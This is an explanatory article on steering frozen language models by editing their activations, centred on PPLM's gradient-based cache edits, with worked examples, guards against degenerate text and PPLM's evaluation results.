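# Steering frozen language models by gradients and optimization, from PPLM to activation differences

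## What does it mean to steer a language model whose weights are fixed?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. What it writes depends on its weights, which are the millions or billions of values set during training, and its activations, which are the values it computes anew for each text. The usual way to change how a model writes is to train it further, which changes the weights. Steering a frozen model means changing its activations while it runs, without changing the weights.

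*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) uses the gradient of a small classifier to push the model's activations towards a topic or a sentiment at every word. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) searches for one vector per sentence that makes the model reproduce that sentence. From 2023, a simpler method spread, which subtracts the activations on one text from those on a contrasting text and adds the difference back into the model's activations. Understanding these methods requires knowing what happens between a prompt and the next word, and what a gradient is.

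### From a prompt to the next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the prompt "So long and thanks for" as a running example. A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, processes this prompt as five tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Both of the early methods steer GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and adds information about the token's position.

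These vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 or more in some larger models. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at each token position, it is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer's update in two steps, which combine to

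$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}) + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ contains the vectors at all positions up to $i$. Attn and FFN are the attention and feedforward parts of the layer, and $x_i^{\text{mid},l}$ is the stream after attention adds its output.

Because everything enters the stream by addition, someone can intervene by adding a vector of their own. A vector added after layer 6 changes the input of layers 7 to 12 and stays in the sum unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

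The feedforward part works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "for", it computes a query vector from "for", and a key vector and a value vector from each of the five tokens. It then compares the query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

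where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and the softmax function turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. If the key of "thanks" matches the query of "for" well, the value of "thanks" makes up a large share of the output. A layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own weights.

Each position can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left. The keys and values of "So long and thanks for" therefore stay the same however the text continues, and programs store them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache. Dathathri and colleagues write it as $H_t$ and summarize the whole transformer as a recurrence:

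$$o_{t+1}, H_{t+1} = \text{LM}(x_t, H_t)$$

The model takes the current token $x_t$ and the cache $H_t$, and returns an output vector $o_{t+1}$ and an enlarged cache. The earlier text affects the next word only through $H_t$. PPLM modifies this cache, which works like changing the earlier text, although the words themselves stay the same.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits $s_i$ into probabilities:

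$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The user chooses the temperature $T$, and a value of 1 leaves the distribution as the model computed it. In the same textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, an illustration for this prompt gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, so with k = 2, "all" comes up 57% of the time and "the" 43%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.58. The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle starts again.

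### Gradients on weights and gradients on activations

The gradient of a quantity is a list of its rates of change, one for each number it depends on. Changing each number by a small amount proportional to its rate raises the quantity, and changing them in the opposite direction lowers it.

Suppose a network has a single weight, $w = 2$, and a text produces a single activation, $h = 3$. The score $s = wh = 6$ measures how positive the text is. Training changes the weight. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $w$ is $h = 3$, so a step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 2.3 and the score to 6.9. The network then uses the new weight for every later text. Steering changes the activation instead. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $h$ is $w = 2$, so the same step size raises the activation to 3.2 and the score to 6.4. The weight is still 2, so the next text starts from the original network.

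Backpropagation, the algorithm that works backwards from a score through the layers, computes both kinds of gradient. Researchers had used the second kind on images long before anyone used it to steer GPT-2. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started with a blank image and changed its pixels step by step to raise a trained classifier's score for one class, until an image characteristic of that class emerged. They note that training uses backpropagation to optimize the weights, whereas their procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) draws the same contrast for the same kind of procedure.

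A gradient step can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move a word slightly toward a happier one, because tokens are discrete. Activations are continuous, which makes them a natural place to apply the gradient in a language model.

Simonyan and colleagues explain that the score of a deep network is a highly non-linear function of its input, so the gradient gives only a linear approximation that holds near the current point. A method that follows gradients therefore has to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, which requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

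### How people controlled text in 2019

A user of GPT-2 could change the prompt, but Keskar, McCann and colleagues (*CTRL*, 2019) considered prompts only a rough guide to what the model would write. There were three main ways to get firmer control, two of which involved training a large model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took a GPT-2 with 774 million weights and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score for it, and has its weights shifted towards higher-scoring text. The scores came from people, indirectly. Labelers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the most positive one, or for a second task the most vividly descriptive one. About 5,000 such choices per task trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which continuation a person would pick. The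 language model then trained on two million continuations of its own with the reward

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta\,\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for continuation $y$ of passage $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ the model as it was before. The second term penalizes continuations that the new model finds much more probable than the old one did. On average it equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Without such a restraint, training for sentiment alone would lead to incoherent text.

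Labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, and raising the number of human choices to 20,000 made little difference. The labelers who judged the result came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training choices, which Ziegler and colleagues themselves call perilous, so the percentages are best read as measuring how well the model fit that pool's taste. Training on human preferences has since become a standard part of building language models, but using it to add attributes to GPT-2 required new human choices, a new training run and another full set of weights for each attribute.

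Keskar and colleagues built control into their model, CTRL, during training. They trained a transformer of 1.63 billion weights from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text and put a control code, such as Horror or Reviews, in front of each training sequence to mark where it came from. The model learned the probability of a text given its code, $p(x|c)$, and a user chooses the code when generating. Given the prompt "A knife", the Horror code produced a scene with a scream and a weeping spider, while the Reviews code produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialized chips. The set of codes is also fixed once training ends. When Dathathri and colleagues wanted to compare CTRL with their own method on seven topics, they found matching codes for five and none for military or space.

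Weighted decoding requires no training of the language model. It leaves the network alone and changes the scores of the candidate words just before one of them is chosen. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, give the general form, in which each candidate $w$ adds to the running score of the reply the amount

$$\log P(w \mid y_{<t}, x) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w; y_{<t}, x)$$

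The first term is the model's log-probability for the word, given the conversation $x$ and the reply so far $y_{<t}$. Each $f_i$ is a feature of the word, such as how rare it is, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much that feature counts.

This works only if the attribute is a property of single words. See and colleagues tried to make a chatbot (an LSTM, an older type of network) ask more questions by favouring words such as "how" and "what". A high weight could produce "Who? When? How?", and a negative weight discouraged statements that merely contained those words, such as "I'm learning how to knit". With a moderate weight on rare words, the bot answered a law student by asking how long they had been studying, but with a large weight it replied with strings of unrelated rare words. Training the control into the model gave a narrower range of specificity but fewer nonsensical replies. The same training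 barely taught the model to stay close to what the other person had just said.

For GPT-2, Dathathri and colleagues implemented weighted decoding by multiplying the probability of every word on a topic list by 11 and rescaling. If "your" is the only listed word, this raises its probability in the prompt above from 0.15 to 0.66. The ratio of "all" to "the" stays at four to three, as would the ratio between any two unlisted words, even if one is closely related to the topic. Changing the activations affects an earlier stage of the computation, and all the later layers work from the changed vectors, so it can in principle shift the probabilities of a whole family of related words at once.

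### Perplexity and BLEU

Any of these interventions can damage the text, and the most common automatic check is perplexity. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among four tokens each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, but not necessarily better writing. Dathathri and colleagues used GPT to compute the perplexity of text from its successor, GPT-2. In their topic experiments, unsteered GPT-2 scored about 40 and CTRL about 24, yet human raters gave them nearly equal marks for fluency, 3.60 and 3.63 out of 5.

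BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores how closely an output matches a particular target sentence. BLEU-4 calculates what fraction of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the target, takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Suppose the target is "so long and thanks for all" and the output is "so long and thanks for everything". Five of six words match, four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three runs of four. The product of these fractions is 1/3 and its fourth root is 0.76, so on the usual scale of 0 to 100 the BLEU score is 76. An exact copy scores 100. "So long and thanks for nothing" also scores 76, because BLEU counts matching words and does not measure meaning. Subramani and colleagues use BLEU to test whether a frozen model has reproduced a sentence exactly, which it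 does well, but it is a poor test of whether a near miss is any good.

Research on steering frozen models addresses two questions. The first is how much control is possible without fine-tuning, given that reinforcement learning and control codes had already shown how much control extensive training could provide. The second is whether finding the right change to the activations requires an optimizer, with its repeated passes through the network, or whether subtracting one set of activations from another works as well.

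## How does PPLM use a classifier's gradient to change what a model writes?

PPLM pairs a frozen GPT-2 with a much smaller attribute model, which scores how strongly a text shows a desired property, such as a topic or sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues used the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their attribute models were either a list of words, which needs no training, or a classifier with about a thousand parameters per class. Just before each new token, PPLM uses the gradient of the attribute model's score to change GPT-2's key-value cache, so that GPT-2 becomes more likely to write text that scores well.

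### Bayes' rule and a method from image generation

A language model gives each text $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and an attribute model gives the probability $p(a|x)$ that the text has attribute $a$. Someone who wants texts about science needs a third quantity, $p(x|a)$, the probability of a text among all texts about science. Bayes' rule obtains it from the other two:

$$p(x|a) = \frac{p(a|x)\,p(x)}{p(a)} \propto p(a|x)\,p(x)$$

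The denominator $p(a)$ is the share of all texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every $x$, so it does not affect comparisons between texts.

GPT-2 might continue "The potato" with a recipe with probability 0.01, a report on potato genetics with probability 0.002, and the words "science science science" with probability one in a million. A science classifier might give these continuations 0.05, 0.9 and 0.99. GPT-2 alone ranks the recipe first and the classifier alone ranks the repeated words first, but multiplying the two probabilities for each continuation gives 0.0005, 0.0018 and about 0.000001, so the genetics report ranks first.

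Generating texts with probability proportional to this product is much harder than computing it for a finished text, as Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019) explain in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*. The obvious procedure, letting GPT-2 write freely and keeping only the texts that the classifier accepts, becomes slower as the wanted attribute becomes rarer. If one text in a thousand is about the wanted topic, each success takes a thousand attempts on average.

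PPLM borrows its name and its way around this problem from work on images. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, started from Langevin sampling, a procedure that repeatedly moves a point up the gradient of its log-probability and adds a little random noise each time. Over many steps the point visits each region roughly as often as the region's probability warrants. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum, and the constant $p(a)$ has no gradient, so each of the two models contributes one term to the update:

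$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(a|x)}{\partial x} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The first term moves the picture towards looking like a picture of anything. The second increases the classifier's confidence that it shows the chosen class, and the third adds noise to make the results more varied. Only the second term uses the classifier, so a user can replace the classifier without changing anything else. Nguyen and colleagues swapped a classifier of 1,000 object classes for one that recognizes 205 kinds of scene, and generated pictures of hotel rooms and alleys with a generator that had not been trained on those classes.

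Methods without the first term produce "fooling images", which people can't recognize even though the classifier is highly confident about them. If the first term is too strong, the images become generic and no longer show the chosen class. The same trade-off applies to PPLM when it generates text.

PPLM also resembles the earlier image work in where it applies the gradient. Searching among raw pixels worked poorly, so Nguyen and colleagues searched among compressed codes that a generator network turns into pictures. They passed the gradient from the classifier back through the generator to the code, just as PPLM passes it from the attribute model back through GPT-2 to the key-value cache.

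PPLM only approximates this kind of sampling, with no guarantee that its texts follow $p(x|a)$ exactly. Its update has no noise term, so its randomness comes from drawing each token. The image version with the best quality also used almost no noise ($\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$). PPLM takes only a few gradient steps per token and never revises a token it has already drawn. The formula still explains why the method needs both a language model and a classifier.

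### One token, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "The issue focused" and the wanted topic is science. PPLM produces the next token through the following steps, in the same order as Uber AI's released program, *run pplm*.

1. GPT-2 reads the text in the ordinary way. This yields the cache $H_t$ for all tokens before the latest one, and the original distribution $p_{t+1}$ over the next token, which PPLM keeps for later.
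2. PPLM creates an edit $\Delta H_t$ of the same shape as the cache, with every number set to zero.
3. GPT-2 processes the latest token again, this time reading from $H_t + \Delta H_t$, and the attribute model computes a score from the result. This is the forward pass.
4. Backpropagation runs from the score back through the attribute model and the layers of GPT-2, and finds the derivative of the score with respect to every number in $\Delta H_t$. This is the backward pass. It changes no weights.
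5. PPLM moves $\Delta H_t$ a small distance in the direction that raises the score.
6. PPLM repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, for a total of 3 to 10 rounds.
7. One more forward pass with the edited cache yields a modified distribution $\tilde{p}_{t+1}$. PPLM blends it with the original distribution, keeps the ten most probable tokens, and draws one of them.

The new token joins the text and the procedure starts again for the next one, with the edited cache in place of a fresh $H_t$. If $g$ stands for the gradient of the score $\log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$ with respect to the edit, the update in step 5 is

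$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where the double bars denote the length (or norm) of the gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size. A step size of zero leaves GPT-2 as it was, and a larger one gives stronger control.

The exponent $\gamma$ determines how much the size of the gradient matters, because the step has length $\alpha \lVert g \rVert^{1-\gamma}$. For a gradient of length 0.01 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01, setting $\gamma = 0$ gives a step of length 0.0001. With $\gamma = 1$, the step is always 0.01 long, whatever the gradient's length. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the step grows to 0.1, and weak gradients produce longer steps than strong ones. PPLM computes a separate norm for each layer of GPT-2, so a layer with small derivatives is still updated.

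### Why PPLM edits only the cache

Earlier text affects the next word only through the cache, so Dathathri and colleagues edit only the cache. When the model predicts the word after "focused", it no longer uses the residual stream at "issue", so changing that vector would have no effect.

Editing the cached key of "issue" changes how closely it matches later queries, and so how much later positions attend to that word. Editing its cached value changes the information those positions receive from it. Dathathri and colleagues describe the result as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". GPT-2 continues "The issue focused" somewhat as if the words had come from an article about science.

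The location of the edit also determines how long it lasts. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, adapted PPLM to BART, a model that reconstructs its input text, to rewrite reviews with a different sentiment. They add their edit to the last hidden vector, just before the model scores the vocabulary. This changes the scores for the current word and affects later words only through the word the model chooses. By contrast, PPLM's edited keys and values stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them.

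Editing the cache also means changing many numbers. GPT-2 at this size has 24 layers, and each token adds a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every layer, for a total of 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers per token. For control with word lists, Dathathri and colleagues change only the entries of the five most recent tokens, which saves computation and gave more fluent passages. Once a token leaves this window, its keys and values stay fixed. With a trained classifier, they edit the whole cache.

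### A list of words as the attribute model

The simplest attribute model is a list of words on a topic, known as a bag of words because their order is irrelevant. The list for science has 48 entries, from "astronomy" and "atom" to "weather" and "weigh". The score is the logarithm of the total probability that the next token is one of them:

$$\log p(a|x) = \log\left(\sum_{i} p_{t+1}[w_i]\right)$$

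The formula adds the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a single probable word is enough for a high score. If it added the logarithms instead, one very improbable word on the list could lower the whole score. Summing the probabilities also makes the upward push on each listed word's logit proportional to the word's current probability, so the gradient favours listed words that already fit the sentence. If "energy" has a probability of 0.02 and "atom" has 0.001, "energy" gets twenty times the push.

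A word list defines a topic only crudely. The science list includes "control", "fact" and "scale", which could appear in writing on almost any subject. The score also covers only one token at a time, so it can't handle words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, and Uber AI's program drops them from the list.

### A worked example with three words

The update is easier to follow in a model small enough to calculate by hand. Its vocabulary is "atom", "game" and "the", and two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, take the place of the whole cache. The logits of the three words are $h_1$, $h_2$ and 0. At $h = (0, 0)$ all three logits are equal, so each word has probability 1/3. The bag contains only "atom", which makes the score

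$$\log p(\text{atom}) = h_1 - \log\left(e^{h_1} + e^{h_2} + 1\right)$$

The derivative with respect to $h_1$ is $1 - p(\text{atom}) = 2/3$, and the derivative with respect to $h_2$ is $-p(\text{game}) = -1/3$, so the gradient is $(2/3, -1/3)$. Raising $h_1$ makes "atom" more likely directly, and lowering $h_2$ does so by making "game" less likely.

This gradient has length about 0.745. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, PPLM divides the gradient by its length and takes a step of length one, to $h = (0.894, -0.447)$. The exponentials of the three logits are now 2.45, 0.64 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.16 and 0.24.

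Weighted decoding would have raised "atom" and left "game" and "the" equal. PPLM changes the activations, so each word's logit changes according to how it depends on them. One of the two activations affects the logit of "game" and neither affects that of "the", so the two words end up unequal even though neither is on the list.

The same dependence can also raise the probability of words that are not on the list. Suppose we add a fourth word, "proton", with a logit of $0.8\,h_1$, and keep "atom" as the only listed word. All four words start with a probability of 0.25. After one step of length one, "atom" rises to 0.40 and "proton" to 0.33, while "game" falls to 0.11 and "the" to 0.16. "Proton" rises because its logit depends on the same activation as that of "atom". In GPT-2, related words presumably share much of what makes them probable, which would explain why Dathathri and colleagues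 saw unlisted topical words become more frequent. In one passage steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first word from the list.

For word lists, Dathathri and colleagues divide the gradient by the largest gradient norm so far in the passage. At the new point in the three-word model, the gradient is $(0.40, -0.16)$, with a length of 0.43. The largest norm is still 0.745, so the second step has a length of 0.58. Dividing by the gradient's own length would make every step one unit long, and the method would push for "atom" just as hard however probable it had become, even though a passage about atoms needs the word only now and then.

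The PPLM paper explains this rule by saying that the updates become smaller where a word from the list is unlikely to appear. In the three-word model the opposite happens, because the gradient shrinks as "atom" becomes more probable. If the explanation holds for GPT-2, the cause must be how the many layers below the logits transform the gradient. Whether or not it holds, the rule prevents PPLM from scaling a weak gradient up to a full-sized update.

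### A trained classifier as the attribute model

A list of words can't capture every attribute. For example, a negative restaurant review may contain no negative words. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on SST-5, a set of movie-review sentences graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

The classifier doesn't read words. It reads the output vectors that GPT-2 computes at each position, just before it scores the vocabulary. For a text of $t$ tokens it averages these vectors and applies a single layer:

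$$\bar{o} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} o_i, \qquad p(a|x) = \text{softmax}_a(W\bar{o} + b)$$

Each grade has one weight for each of the 1,024 numbers in $\bar{o}$ and one constant, for 1,025 parameters per grade and 5,125 in all. Training changes only these parameters and again leaves GPT-2 frozen. A classifier this small can work because GPT-2 has already done most of the processing of the text. Madotto and colleagues add that recognizing positive text is easier than writing it.

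A word list scores the probabilities of the next token directly, but this classifier scores a text. To steer with it, PPLM has to extend the text by one token, compute the output vector at the new position, and include it in the average. The next token is drawn at random, though, and a gradient can't pass through a random draw. If the probability of "good" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the draw still returns either "good" or some other word, so there is no gradual change for a derivative to measure.

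PPLM sidesteps the draw by feeding in a blend of all possible next tokens. Each token $w$ has an embedding $E_w$, the vector that GPT-2's lookup table assigns to it. PPLM weights every embedding by the modified probability of its token and adds them up:

$$\bar{e} = \sum_{w} \tilde{p}_{t+1}[w]\, E_w$$

GPT-2 processes this expected embedding as if it were an ordinary token. For example, in a language with only two words, "good" (embedding 1) and "bad" (embedding −1), probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 give an expected embedding of 0.20. If the probability of "good" rises to 0.61, the expected embedding rises to 0.22. The classifier's score also changes slightly, and backpropagation can compute the score's gradient back through the probabilities to the cache.

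The blend gives a biased estimate, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge, because the score of an average input generally differs from the average of the scores. If the rest of the network just squared its input, "good" and "bad" would each give 1, but the blend would give 0.04. GPT-2 also wasn't trained on such blends. REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax trick both avoid the plain blend. REINFORCE samples actual tokens and makes the ones that scored well more probable, while Gumbel-softmax replaces the sampling with a noisy approximation that has a gradient. Dathathri and colleagues used neither because both would slow convergence. They also decided against picking the token with the highest classifier score, which would make the texts less varied and could make the language degenerate.

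PPLM's released code runs the expected embedding through GPT-2 with the unedited cache and blocks the gradient through the output vectors of earlier positions. The classifier's gradient can therefore reach the edit only through the next token's probabilities. Otherwise, the edit could lower the classifier's loss by shifting the output vectors themselves, without changing the words GPT-2 writes.

Attribute models contribute log-probabilities, so a user can combine several by adding their scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Madaan and colleagues point out that this allows simple logic. For example, a review about kitchens and electronics but nothing electrical would use $p(\text{kitchen}|x) \cdot p(\text{electronics}|x) \cdot [1 - p(\text{electrical}|x)]$. To steer away from toxic language, Dathathri and colleagues used a toxicity classifier and followed its gradient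 in the opposite direction. They also combined lists for winter, politics and kitchens with the positive-sentiment classifier, though Madotto and colleagues concede that such passages lose some coherence as the model merges the topics.

### Keeping the text readable

If PPLM followed only the attribute model's gradient, the text would soon become high-scoring nonsense. A word-list score rises wherever "science" appears, and an average of output vectors can look very positive when every word is praise. Neither score measures grammar. Madotto and colleagues give "great great great great great" as an example of text optimized for positivity alone. Such text is the language counterpart of a fooling image, and the remedy is also to bring $p(x)$ back in. PPLM does this twice, once while editing the cache and again when drawing the token.

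The first guard penalizes the edit for moving GPT-2's predictions too far. It uses the KL divergence between the modified and the original distribution, so each update follows the gradient of

$$\log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) - \lambda_{KL} \sum_{w} \tilde{p}_{t+1}[w] \log \frac{\tilde{p}_{t+1}[w]}{p_{t+1}[w]}$$

with $\lambda_{KL} = 0.01$. The divergence is large when the edit makes a word probable that the original model considered very unlikely. Ziegler and colleagues had used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, where it restrained a change of the weights. Here it restrains a temporary edit to the activations.

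At a weight of 0.01, this divergence penalty has little effect. It contributes nothing in the first round for the first new token, because the cache is still unedited and the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum. From the second new token on, the cache already contains earlier edits, so the penalty can have an effect from the first round. In the three-word example, the divergence after the first step is 0.16, and in the second step the penalty's gradient cancels less than one percent of the attribute's gradient. The penalty's gradient grows when the edit promotes words that were originally very unlikely, which is when the penalty is most needed.

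The second guard, geometric-mean fusion, leaves the cache alone and changes the final distribution. PPLM draws the next token from

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\; \tilde{p}_{t+1}^{\;\gamma_{gm}}\; p_{t+1}^{\;1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

where $\beta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. A weight $\gamma_{gm}$ of 1 uses only the modified distribution, and a weight of 0 only the original. Dathathri and colleagues found that values between 0.8 and 0.95 work well. In the three-word example, fusion at 0.9 changes the probabilities from 0.60, 0.16 and 0.24 to about 0.57, 0.17 and 0.26, a small step back towards equality.

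Fusion has a much greater effect on words to which the original model gave a low probability. If two words are equally probable after the edit, but the original model gave one a thousandth of the other's probability, fusion with a weight of 0.9 makes that word half as probable as the other, and a weight of 0.8 makes it a quarter as probable. This happens because fusion takes a geometric mean, in which a very low probability in either distribution counts heavily. An ordinary weighted average would barely lower the word's probability. With a weight of 0.9, a modified probability of 0.5 and an original one of 0.0005 would average to 0.45.

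In both guards, the original distribution is GPT-2's prediction, made with an unedited cache, from the words written so far, including those that steering produced. This helps while the text is coherent, because unedited GPT-2 gives higher probability to sensible continuations. Once a passage has begun to repeat itself, though, unedited GPT-2 probably predicts more repetition too, so the guards do less to prevent it.

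The guards fail if the step size is large enough. Dathathri and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The potato" and steered it towards science at increasing step sizes, with everything else unchanged. At 0.001, GPT-2 wrote about the potato as a food and a medicinal plant. At 0.01, the passage cited researchers from Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it moved on to electron spin resonance. At 0.05, it opened with a laboratory and then broke down into repeating the word "experiment". At 0.1, it broke down within the first sentence.

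The threshold varies between passages, and others broke down at a strength of 0.03. For these, Dathathri and colleagues tried stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens. One passage that had collapsed into "experiment experiment" then described, in complete sentences, how the brain responds to food. By that point the text is already about science, so GPT-2 is likely to stay on the subject without further updates.

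### Choosing among several samples

PPLM can also use the attribute model without computing a gradient. It can write several passages from the same prompt, score each with the attribute model using only forward passes, and keep the one with the highest score.

The score alone would tend to favor the repetitive text that the guards are meant to prevent, since a passage full of listed words scores well. Dathathri and colleagues therefore first discard passages with too little variety. They count the distinct single words, pairs and triples in a passage, divide each count by the passage's length, and take the mean. A passage of one word repeated 50 times has only one distinct word, pair and triple, so its mean is 0.02. For topics, they discarded passages with a mean below 0.85.

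The settings they used differ with the kind of attribute model:

| Setting | Topic (word list) | Sentiment (classifier) | Toxicity (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of updating per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exponent γ | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fusion weight | 0.9 (0.8 for religion) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Part of the cache edited | last 5 tokens | all tokens | all tokens |
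| Passages per batch | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Cut-off for variety | 0.85 | 0.9 | none |

PPLM takes more and larger gradient steps for sentiment than for topics, and the fusion weight keeps more of the edit. Dathathri and colleagues kept the three best passages from one batch of ten for topics, and the best passage from each of three batches for sentiment. The toxicity setting generates one passage per batch, so there is no ranking, and any improvement must come from the gradient alone.

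Ranking passages and editing the cache can each be done without the other. A user can rank passages from an untouched GPT-2, or edit the cache and accept the first passage that comes out. Dathathri and colleagues ran all four combinations, with and without each step, which makes it possible to measure how much of PPLM's control comes from the gradient and how much from choosing among samples.

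## How well did PPLM work, and what did it cost?

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM in 2019 on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, with seven topics and two sentiments. For each topic, GPT-2 continued 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on" and "To conclude,", three times each, for a total of 420 passages across all topics. For each sentiment, it continued 15 openings, such as "The chicken" and "The year is 1910.", also three times each, for a total of 90 across both sentiments. They produced the full set in four ways: with plain GPT-2, with reranking alone (keeping the highest-scoring passages from batches of ten), with gradients alone, and with both reranking and gradients.

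Nine outside annotators compared the passages in pairs without knowing which method had produced each one. For each pair, they marked one passage, both or neither as having the wanted topic or sentiment. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators also rated the fluency of each passage from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topics) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
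|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking alone | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients alone | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

### Topics

Nearly all of the control over topics came from the gradients. Reranking could add little because few passages were on topic. If one passage in nine is on topic, a batch of ten contains 1.1 on average, so even a perfect ranking that keeps three of the ten would get at most 37% on topic. The actual figure was only 15.8%, which suggests that a word list is also a poor measure of what a passage is about.

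A word list also doesn't specify which sense of a word is meant. Dathathri and colleagues tried some deliberately odd combinations of topic and prompt, for which they had to double or triple the step size. A passage about a pizza restaurant, steered towards outer space, contained the phrase "space to accommodate two additional space spaces", where the first "space" means room.

Control varied widely between topics. With gradients and reranking together, 69% of the politics passages and 64% of the computer passages were on topic, but only 41% of the legal and 27% of the military ones were. (Dathathri and colleagues name computers and space as the hard topics, which doesn't match their own per-topic figures.) Some of the variation reflects what the model tends to write anyway, since plain GPT-2 already wrote about politics in 20% of passages and about military matters in 4%. That can't explain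 all of it, because plain GPT-2 wrote about computers in only 8%.

### Sentiment

For sentiment, reranking alone did about as well as gradients alone, and it did so without harming fluency. The averages hide a large difference between the two sentiments, though. The detailed results also include a third classifier, for clickbait, the style of headlines written to attract clicks:

| Attribute | Plain GPT-2 | Reranking alone | Gradients alone | Both |
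|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Negative | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |
| Clickbait | 36.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 60.7% |

Gradients alone made GPT-2 far more positive but hardly changed how often it was negative or wrote clickbait. With 45 passages per attribute, a difference of three points could easily be chance. But adding gradients to reranking raised the negative score from 54.8% to 72.6%. Plausibly, the gradients produced more strong examples but also more broken passages, and reranking then picked out the strong ones. The fluency ratings fit this explanation. They fell from 3.54 to 2.79 with gradients alone and recovered to 3.29 with reranking added, which also discards repetitive passages.

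Reranking helped much more with sentiment than with topics. Dathathri and colleagues point out that GPT-2 writes negative sentences fairly often, so a batch of ten usually contains some. This doesn't explain the gain for positive sentiment, where plain GPT-2 succeeded only 3.7% of the time and reranking still added 24 points. Selection was also stricter for sentiment, keeping one passage in ten instead of three.

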